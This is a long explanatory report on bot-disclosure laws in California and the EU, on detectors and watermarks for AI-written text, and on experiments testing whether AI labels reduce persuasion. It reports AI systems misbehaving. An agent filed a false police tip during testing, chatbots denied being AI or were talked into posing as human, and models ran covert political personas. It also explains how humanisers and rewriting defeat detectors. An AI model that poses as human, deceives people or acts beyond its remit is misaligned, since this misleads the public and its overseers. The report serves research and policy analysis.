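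A shop that uses a language model to answer customers breaks the BOT Act only if it hides the machine in order to deceive people about what it is selling. SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports a similar exclusion in Washington. In Utah the shop must answer honestly if a customer asks whether they are talking to AI. Article 50(1) requires a notice in every case, and the duty falls on the company that built the chatbot, which may be the shop itself. Employees who use AI to draft replies, then check and send them, don't need to say so.

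When a person posts text that a model drafted, the BOT Act doesn't apply because a person runs the account, and SB 243 doesn't apply either. In Europe, Article 50(1) doesn't apply because the reader is dealing with a person. Article 50(2) requires the model's provider to mark the text, but a mark stored in a file is lost when someone copies the words into a post. A volunteer posting in their own time doesn't have to add a label, but if a paid campaign worker posts about politics, the employer would be responsible for a label unless someone had properly reviewed the text.

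If Article 50(4) had applied in 2016 and the Internet Research Agency had used a language model, the agency would have had to label its posts as AI-generated, though nobody would expect it to have complied. Its employees might have checked every post, but the exemption also requires someone to take public responsibility for the text, which the agency couldn't have done without exposing itself.

AI agents, which are language-model systems that act on websites and accounts, often on someone's behalf, can contact strangers unasked. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Fortune reported that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting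 it "unacceptable".

The BOT Act does not cover this case, because the recipient was outside California, the tip had nothing to do with a sale or an election, and nobody intended to deceive the police. It's also unclear whether filling in a web form counts as running an "online account". SB 243 covers only companion chatbots. AB 410 would have come closer, because it required no intent to deceive and covered any subject, though it too applied only to communication with people in California.

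If the agent had sent the same tip to a European police force, Article 50(1) would probably have applied. The Commission expects providers to design agents to disclose what they are wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, and to name the person they are acting for. The guidelines also include AI actions that prompt a human response, as a tip to the police is meant to do, which weakens the argument a company could make that a one-way form is not an interaction. The exemption for testing would not help the company, since it ends once a system is on the market and never covers tests in real-world conditions.

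A disclosure notice would have let the officers discount the false tip, and if it had named Anthropic, they could have contacted the company in July. But a duty to disclose works only if the agent follows its instructions, and this agent was already doing something its makers had not intended.

### Enforcement so far

Breaking the BOT Act can cost up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Epiq's *California Online Bot Law*. AB 410's penalty was lower, at $1,000, so the bill's advantage was that it made violations easier to prove.

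Neither committee analysis of AB 410, a bill to strengthen the BOT Act, cites any case under the law, although the law had been in force for nearly six years. Staff might have left cases out, and companies can settle complaints privately, but a successful prosecution would have been an obvious thing to mention to legislators deciding whether to add penalties.

Article 50 has far stronger enforcement provisions than the 2018 law. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone can lodge a complaint. The AI Office supervises providers that build chatbots on their own general-purpose models, including those behind the best-known chatbots. Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following a code of practice that the Commission published in June 2026, and those that don't sign it should expect more questions from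 regulators. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits.

By early December 2026, the duty to identify chatbots had applied for four months, and the duty to mark content had applied to older systems for a few days. It was too early to judge the rules by their fines.

Some evidence on voluntary disclosure predates these rules. Assembly staff found in 2025 that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama identified themselves as AI before use. ChatGPT did not, though it always displayed a warning that its answers might be wrong. In 2024 tests by the magazine WIRED, which both analyses discuss, Meta's celebrity-style chatbots carried the label "AI by Meta" but denied in conversation that they were machines. Asked if it was an AI, one replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" A customer-service bot from Bland AI had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but WIRED easily talked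 it into posing as a human.

These few tests are not an audit, but they suggest that adding a banner is much easier than making a language model answer truthfully every time. Meta's chatbots would have passed a regulator's check for the banner alone, but AB 410 and the Commission's guidelines also call for truthful answers.

### Whether the duty can reach people who mean to deceive

The fifth assumption behind bot disclosure is that authorities can enforce it against people who intend to deceive. The Assembly's own staff did not believe this, writing that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". Their case for AB 410 was that notices from honest companies would teach consumers that bots are everywhere and make them more alert.

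Authorities can catch some deceivers, but so far they have done so under laws other than disclosure laws. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls, $6 million in 2024 for falsifying the calls' caller identification. The Federal Trade Commission had earlier used its long-standing power over deceptive business practices against Devumi. In both cases the operator was in the United States, and once investigators had identified who was behind the scheme, they did not need a disclosure law.

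Article 50 instead places duties on the maker of the system, who is usually identifiable and has something to lose. A deceiver who uses a commercial model may therefore spread marked text without knowing it is marked. This is the most important improvement on the BOT Act, which relied on deceivers to be honest.

The improvement has limits. Someone who downloads an open model and builds a bot from it takes over the provider's duties, and the people who published the model's components have none. The Act also defines a provider as someone who offers a system under their own name, which fits covert operators poorly. The rules cover foreign operators who intend their output for Europe, but a fine of 3% of turnover does little to deter an organisation that European authorities can't identify or that a hostile government funds.

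Marks on commercial text may also go unchecked, because Article 50(2) requires providers to offer a way of checking them, but Article 50 doesn't require the platforms where political bots post to use it. In the United States, text may often carry no mark. The marking rules in California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 cover images, video and sound but not text, which is mostly what social bots post.

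## Can people or software tell a language model from a person?

The marks that Article 50 requires help only people who check for them. Someone who meets a stranger on social media can usually judge only by the stranger's words, perhaps with the help of a program that estimates whether a model wrote them.

### Conversation tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this game with language models. Each judge chatted with both partners on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that one was a machine. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 students and paid online participants took part across the experiments.

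The researchers tested two versions each of GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1. In one version, they also told the model to act as an introverted, nerdy student who knew internet culture well.

| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% |
| ELIZA, the program from the 1960s | 23% |
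| GPT-4o, without | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, judges picked it as the human more often than the real people it competed with. The models also passed when the test was repeated with 15-minute conversations. Bergen said they passed by making human-like mistakes, and that knowledge had little to do with it.

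Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) reused the transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench* and report that judges' accuracy had no consistent relationship with their age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots.

Jones and Bergen had written the character themselves, and Bergen suspected that models still needed people to tell them how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that the players received and let it write its own instructions. They also ran the game in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse because Finnish has less training data and a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. In 36 games, judges chose correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times.

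There were too few games to rule out that judges had a moderate ability to spot the machine. Their reasons are more informative. Many took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a person, and judgements based on language were wrong significantly more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

Spoken conversation is still harder to fake. People judged dialogues correctly 73% of the time in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that talk aloud.

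### Judging posts

Someone reading a post has less to work with because they can't question its writer. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people short discussion threads and asked them to pick out the replies written by bots, which ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Readers were right 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The people in those threads had also been playing assigned characters, so some of the human replies may have sounded artificial too.

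Readers tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the posts that a model had altered. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to recognise. The result for altered posts is hard to interpret because some were light revisions of a person's text, so a reader who answered "human" was partly right.

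*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a self-description 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. This need not contradict the conversation tests, where chatbot use made no consistent difference. An article gives an experienced reader far more text to examine than a five-minute chat, and writing with a model daily is more specific practice than general chatbot use.

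The bots of 2016 also passed for people when someone saw a single post. Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) write in *Sleeper Social Bots* that a quick look through an old bot's posting history exposed it, because it kept returning to one topic with the same phrases. They built bots on GPT-4 Turbo, gave each a 100-word biography, and had them spread five falsehoods about an invented California ballot measure on a private social network. The bots reworded the falsehoods each time and answered objections. College students who spent 20 minutes talking with five bots and five members of the research team failed to identify the bots.

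That was a demonstration with few participants, and the team did not run the same test with 2016-style bots. Doshi and colleagues also describe the Internet Research Agency as a "troll farm operated by bots", repeating the mistake that reporters made in 2017. Their main point is still sound. In 2016, a reader could check a suspicious account by scrolling through its past posts, but a language model can now write a history that passes this check.

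### How detectors and marking work

Detectors of AI-written text analyze the words and, unlike Botometer, don't use how often an account posts or whom it follows. There are two main kinds.

One kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The detector looks up the probability of every word the writer chose, takes the geometric mean, and inverts it to get a number called perplexity. If that mean is 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies from one passage to another, because people tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones.

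The other kind is a classifier, which learns from many labelled examples of human and AI text, much as Botometer learned from labelled accounts. The research group Epoch AI says that the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, and that its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. To reduce false positives, Pangram's makers repeatedly look for human texts that their software mistakes for AI and train it on those.

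Detectors such as GPTZero measure how closely a text resembles the output of known language models. Hager and colleagues had GPTZero pick out the human conversation in pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's game. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the human judges on the same pairs. Its accuracy held when the model was playing a character, while the human judges' accuracy fell to 40%. But it was right only 59% of the time on transcripts from ELIZA, which a modern reader should easily recognize as a machine.

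A detector of text written by language models would have been no use against social bots in 2016, because people had written most of the messages that the bots copied and reposted. The detector would have been correct to classify those messages as human-written.

Marking works differently because whoever runs the model deliberately puts a signal in the text. In a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model favours one half, the "green" words. Readers notice nothing, but software that has the rule can count the green words. In an unmarked text, about half the words are green by chance. Fewer than one unmarked 200-word text in ten million would contain 140 or more green words. In a 30-word post, the same proportion, 21 or more green words, would occur by chance in about one unmarked post in 50.

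A company can therefore calculate its watermark's false-positive rate in advance, whereas the maker of a detector has to estimate it from samples of human writing. But the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Radivojevic and colleagues point out that a malicious user can choose a model that doesn't add one, and that stronger watermarks make the text worse. Rewriting the text also removes some of the watermark's green words.

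### How often detectors are wrong

OpenAI released a classifier to detect AI writing in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on long, unedited text, though people still cite OpenAI's classifier as proof that detection doesn't work.

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, novels and reviews, and had four language models write matching ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Each missed less than 3% of the AI passages. An older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages at the same cut-off.

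Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, most of them fiction. Flagging none of 495 passages is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a site with 100 million human posts a day could have as many as 600,000 wrongly flagged daily.

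Detectors do worse when someone tries to evade them. Epoch AI gave models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style, and the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran AI-written abstracts of academic papers through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96% of them. Pangram did well against a different humaniser in Jabarian and Imas's test a year earlier, so results for one humaniser may not hold for another.

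Karr and colleagues also asked a model to improve the prose of real abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and from 2023 to 2025. The ideas were still the scholars' own, but the detectors flagged many of the revised abstracts.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, about 500 words | 0% flagged | 0% flagged | Epoch AI |
| Human, under 50 words | 0% to 2.5% flagged, by genre | 0% to 3.3% flagged, by genre | Jabarian and Imas |
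| AI, from a simple request | 0% missed | 1% missed | Epoch AI |
| AI, imitating a real author | 10% missed | 11% missed | Epoch AI |
| AI, after a humaniser | 97% to 99% missed | 96% missed | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstract that a model revised | 64% to 80% flagged | 38% to 49% flagged | Karr and colleagues |

Social bots are particularly hard to detect from short posts. In a short text, a single unusual word can move a detector's score further, so the scores of human texts spread out and more of them cross any fixed cut-off. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a detector for Kazakh that wrongly flagged 27% of 50-word human passages at the default cut-off. Training it on shorter texts reduced that rate to 13%. Setting a separate cut-off for that length brought it down to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only about two-thirds of the AI passages. *How Short Is Too Short?*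 (2026) proposes that a detector should be able to answer "not enough text", which would be the right answer for many social-media posts.

Detectors may also misjudge some groups more often than others. A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found that seven detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native writers used a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

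Those detectors are now old. Turnitin later reported that its own detector made significantly more mistakes on non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Nearly every social-media post is shorter than that. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reported separate results for non-native writers, so their low error rates don't show whether detectors still make more mistakes on this group.

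### From posts to accounts

An account is easier to classify than a single post because it supplies more text. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues trained detectors to classify accounts. The team, which includes Filippo Menczer, one of Botometer's makers, considers older methods based on profiles and networks ineffective against sophisticated AI bots.

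The researchers took 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and the messaging service Telegram. For each message, they had models write a substitute based on a description of the real author and, in some cases, examples of the author's replies elsewhere. They trained detectors on these pairs and tested them on real AI-run Twitter accounts. On single posts, the best detector scored a random AI post above a random human one 72% of the time. When it averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, it scored a random AI account above a random human one 99% of the time. With about 20 posts per account, it did so 97% of the time.

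These results are much better than Botometer's on unfamiliar accounts. The comparison favors the new detectors, though, because the Twitter accounts in the test date from 2023 and had accidentally revealed that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their software may struggle with today's more advanced bots. They also found that larger models, and models that had seen more of a person's writing, produced text harder to detect. They advise against using the software to ban accounts automatically.

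Researchers who build AI-text detectors have a lasting advantage over those of the Botometer period, because they can know for certain which of their examples are AI-written. In the Botometer period, researchers trained and tested their software on accounts that somebody had judged to be bots. For AI text, they can take human examples from before 2020, which no current model can have produced, and generate the AI examples themselves. However, a covert operator's text may not resemble those examples.

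### How much of the web is AI-written

Now that detectors are better, people are again publishing estimates of how much online content comes from machines. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses EditLens, a model that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text on a scale from 0 to 1, to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. The paper also cites an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long posts on the site.

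Wu and colleagues handled their scores more carefully than most bot-counters did in 2017. They did not turn the scores into a count of AI posts, and they compared recent posts with posts from 2012 to 2022. The recent posts scored much higher on average, but the two groups overlapped. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random recent post would outscore a random old one about 74% of the time. The American authors' average score of 0.49 therefore does not mean that AI wrote 49% of their posts. The study also left out posts of fewer than 50 words, so its results do not describe LinkedIn as a whole.

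Where AI writing is common, false positives distort estimates of its share less than they distorted bot counts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts will barely change an estimate of 40%. Where AI writing is rare, false positives cause the same problem described earlier for Botometer.

The definition of "AI-written" can matter more than a detector's error rate. In 2025 the marketing-software company Ahrefs reported that 74% of 900,000 new web pages contained AI-written text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written and nearly 72% were a mixture. A journalist could use the same data to report that almost none of the pages were AI-written or that about three-quarters were.

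The same problem affects academic uses of detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero misclassified very few human essays when the researchers counted only its "AI" verdicts. The false-positive rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

The share of posts written with AI also can't be read as the share written by bots, since most of the LinkedIn authors are presumably real people who use a model to write faster. They have a reason to, since Wu and colleagues found that the same person's posts drew slightly more comments and reactions when AI had done more of the writing, mainly because those posts were longer and contained fewer links. The people who used AI most wrote about politics less than the others did. Counting their posts as the work of social bots would repeat the mistake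 of the Botometer studies, this time with a detector that had classified the text correctly.

### Accounts found in use

The AI accounts in the test by Trokhymovych and colleagues come from "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer described in 2023. The accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, promoted suspicious websites, and liked and retweeted one another. Yang and Menczer found them by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT uses when it refuses a request. The operators had not filtered these refusals out before posting.

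Radivojevic and colleagues point out that only this accident exposed the network. A careful operator could have deleted such messages with a simple filter. The fox8 network is therefore evidence that people were running AI bots by 2023, but it doesn't establish how many other AI bots there were.

AI companies can also catch operators from what customers ask their models to write. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Twitter and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like, share or reply. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In June 2025 OpenAI described covert operations from China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines that had used ChatGPT, and said most had reached few real people. Ben Nimmo,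 who led OpenAI's investigations, said the operations had generally not gained more engagement by using AI.

Like Twitter's and Facebook's disclosures about Russia in 2017 and 2018, this evidence shows real operations with mostly small audiences. But it is biased, because a company can report only the operations it notices among its own customers, which excludes anyone running an open model on a private computer. Engagement is also a poor measure of operations that aim for long conversations with a few people.

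The clearest case of AI accounts passing unnoticed was an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts' personas included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had consented.

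Their draft reported that the comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change someone's mind, measured by how often users publicly said that they had, according to iAfrica. It also said that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had asked the users whether they suspected anything, and the forum's rules discourage people from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith. Some may have had doubts and kept quiet. But the posting went on for four months without being exposed, so any suspicion did not lead to action.

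The moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and complained to the university. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reported that Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. The principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), though the university stood by its approval of the study. Without the full results, other researchers can't check how the persuasion figures compare AI and human comments.

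### Warnings about swarms

In January 2026 the journal Science published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a warning by 22 researchers and public figures, including Menczer and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe groups of AI-controlled personas that work together, enter online communities and adapt to the people they meet. They worry less about any one persuasive post than about false agreement. If dozens of apparently independent people hold an opinion, others may come to think it is normal, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*.

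This is the old concern about scripts that made a hashtag look popular, which Senator Hertzberg also raised about fake crowds, but each member of the crowd can now have a different voice. The article therefore proposes that platforms stop judging posts one at a time and look for agreement or timing that would be very unlikely among independent people, as idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) explains. The article also proposes ways for people to verify themselves without giving up their privacy, and an observatory where researchers would share evidence.

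Looking for coordination does not require deciding whether a model wrote a given text. It would also catch trolls, whom neither Botometer nor an AI-text detector is designed to find. But the earlier test of this approach on Twitter showed that it can misclassify real supporters of a cause who coordinate.

Graham sees the reaction to bots as a moral panic, but he accepts that language models have made convincing bots much cheaper to produce. He proposes rules that would make low-quality automation less profitable across all platforms. Schroeder and colleagues also want to limit the money people can make from fake engagement. The two sides differ over how alarmed to be, and no published measurement of a working swarm's effect on voters yet supports either one.

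### When a person and a model share the writing

Under the BOT Act, an account is a bot if software does substantially all of its posting. Language models have made this harder to determine, because a person and a machine can now write a single sentence together as well as share an account.

In the Zurich experiment, for example, models wrote the comments, but the researchers reviewed each one before posting to ensure that it contained nothing "harmful or unethical", as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. A "bot" label would have left out the role of the researchers, who chose the false identities and approved the words, but a "human" label would have been more misleading, since models wrote the comments.

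A detector's score alone isn't enough to tell whether a model wrote a text or only revised it, or whose ideas the text contains. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that a model had written from scratch and between 64% and 80% of those that a model had only revised. Jabarian and Imas consider this the next problem for detection software, since an institution may want to treat a student who used a model to fix their grammar differently from one who submitted a model's essay. EditLens replaces the labels "human" and "AI" with a scale, which is better for research. But a law that requires disclosure needs a point on the scale where the duty begins, and lawmakers can't use the software to decide where that point should be.

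Three separate facts are involved: who wrote the words, who ran the account, and whether the account was honest about who was behind it.

| Account | Who wrote the words | Who ran it | Honest about who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that retweeted a candidate in 2016 | People | Software | Usually not |
| An Internet Research Agency troll | People | People, perhaps with some software | No |
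| A fox8 account | A model | Software | No |
| A Zurich account on Reddit | A model, with human review | Researchers and software | No |
| A LinkedIn user who drafts with a model | A model and a person | A person | Usually |

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and Botometer tried to estimate whether a person or software ran an account. Neither measures whether the account was honest about who was behind it, which is what most people mean when they complain of being deceived. An accurate AI-text detector would clear a troll in St Petersburg who wrote their own posts under a false identity, and flag a LinkedIn user who posted AI-written text under their real name.

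## What happens when people are told they face a machine

Disclosure rules rest on the beliefs that bots do harm because people don't know they are dealing with a machine, and that telling them removes the harm. California's legislators had no experiments on either belief when they passed the BOT Act in 2018. The first relevant experiments appeared in 2019.

### Sales calls and a game of trust

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which either chatbots or human workers made structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said what it was before the conversation began, the purchase rate fell by about four fifths. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought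 it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a person or a program. In this game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about their opponent and lied to the rest. People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing a program. This gap opened in the second round and lasted the whole game, however well the program behaved. The programs were better than people at keeping cooperation going, but only when players believed they were human. Telling another 190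 players that people do better when they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

Disclosure had a large effect in both experiments, but not the one legislators intended. Neither team measured whether anyone believed something false. In the game, players who cooperated more also earned more, so distrusting the program probably cost people money. The sales experiment fits the commercial half of the BOT Act fairly well, since a customer who hangs up can't be deceived about the product, but nobody had yet run an equivalent experiment for politics.

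### Labels on political arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

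Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95% range from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more, so it could have removed about a sixth of the effect at most. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't ignored it. Older readers were the exception, as their support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. In the published version, Gallegos and colleagues note that the word "expert" may have made the machine more credible, so a plainer or more sceptical label might work differently.

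Adrian Rauchfleisch, who had earlier tested Botometer, and Andreas Jungherr ran an experiment with a persuasive chatbot in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide its aim. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy, while those who saw a prominent EU-style label before the chat and a banner throughout moved 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

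These two experiments compare a label with no label, which is the choice a lawmaker faces. A social bot does worse than leave out the label, because it poses as a person. Two teams tested this deception more directly by having a chatbot argue people out of conspiracy theories and telling some of them that they were talking to a human.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people talking to an AI that their partner was either an AI or an "expert". Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 10 points, and how the partner was described made no significant difference. Of those told it was an expert, 45% referred to a human in their comments and 21% suspected a machine, but excluding the latter did not change the result.

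Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a different result with theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by 13 among those who thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People found the AI less neutral than the supposed human, although Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to help because a machine might seem neutral.

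| Experiment | People | What the AI label was compared with | Effect of the AI label on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | No label | 0.1 points more |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | "Policy expert" | 1.0 point less, not significant |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | No label | No measurable difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 | "Expert" | No measurable difference |
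| Ballot and colleagues | About 550 | A named human role | 5.9 points less |

The gap in Ballot's experiment may be somewhat too large, because the team left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and such people may also be harder to persuade. But the result can't be dismissed. Ballot and colleagues think that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and that the public has grown warier of chatbots. If they are right, a label can weaken persuasion on some subjects. Here the label weakened a correction, so people who knew they were talking to a machine ended up believing more of a conspiracy theory than those who didn't.

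### Telling people what the machine is for

A third group in the British experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points, half as much as the other groups' views did. They argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were hardly angrier. The card contained three pieces of information at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

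A much vaguer warning may be enough to reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds about housing or another political topic. In the main estimate, the warning cut the change in views by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would take had no measurable additional effect.

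Orchinik and Rand got "half" by averaging the percentage reduction across topics. Measured in points, the reduction was closer to a quarter, because people without the warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale and the warning reduced that by about 2 points. Either way, the warning reduced persuasion more than an AI label did in the two experiments that compared a label with no label, and it did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

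Suggesting to people that a chatbot is politically biased has a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 experiment, short messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less able to correct participants' misconceptions, and participants pushed back more during the conversation. As with the COVID-19 theories, resisting the chatbot helped people keep a false belief.

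These experiments suggest that people respond differently when told a chatbot's purpose, which the notice required by Article 50(1) leaves out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require a sponsor's name, as a better model for chatbots that campaign. But only the operator knows the purpose, and an operator can lie about it, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

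### Why trust can fall while the argument keeps its force

AI labels may have failed in the British experiment because people already knew they were talking to a machine. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that was never there. Prior knowledge can't explain the result for written messages in Gallegos's experiment, where only 31% of the readers who saw no label thought a machine had written the text. For most of them, a label would have been new information.

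The content is a better explanation for the persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. The models persuaded people by supplying a lot of information quickly. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The following year the group ran 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people 4.6 points further. The average model reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers forced a model to write at human speed and length, its checkable claims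 fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for about 89% of the differences in persuasion. The slower pace also changed other things, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result.

People can think less of a source and still accept its point, because a fact about unemployment or drug prices is as relevant from a machine as from a person. Experiments that measure opinions of the source separately from acceptance of the point find this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. In another, readers disliked vaccine messages more when they were labeled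 as written by an AI. Ratings alone can therefore make labels seem more effective at reducing persuasion than they are.

The explanation also has limits, because all these messages relied on evidence. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI text that imitates a personal appeal. The secret accounts on Reddit, for example, included a supposed survivor of sexual assault, a claim that has no force once readers know that no such person exists. The bots of 2016 are a more extreme case, because a script that retweets a slogan makes no argument. It only gives the impression that one more person agrees, and an honest, visible label would probably destroy that impression. Labels therefore seem most likely to work on the type of bot that prompted the first laws, but none of these experiments tested them on a crowd of accounts.

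### How much persuasion there is to prevent

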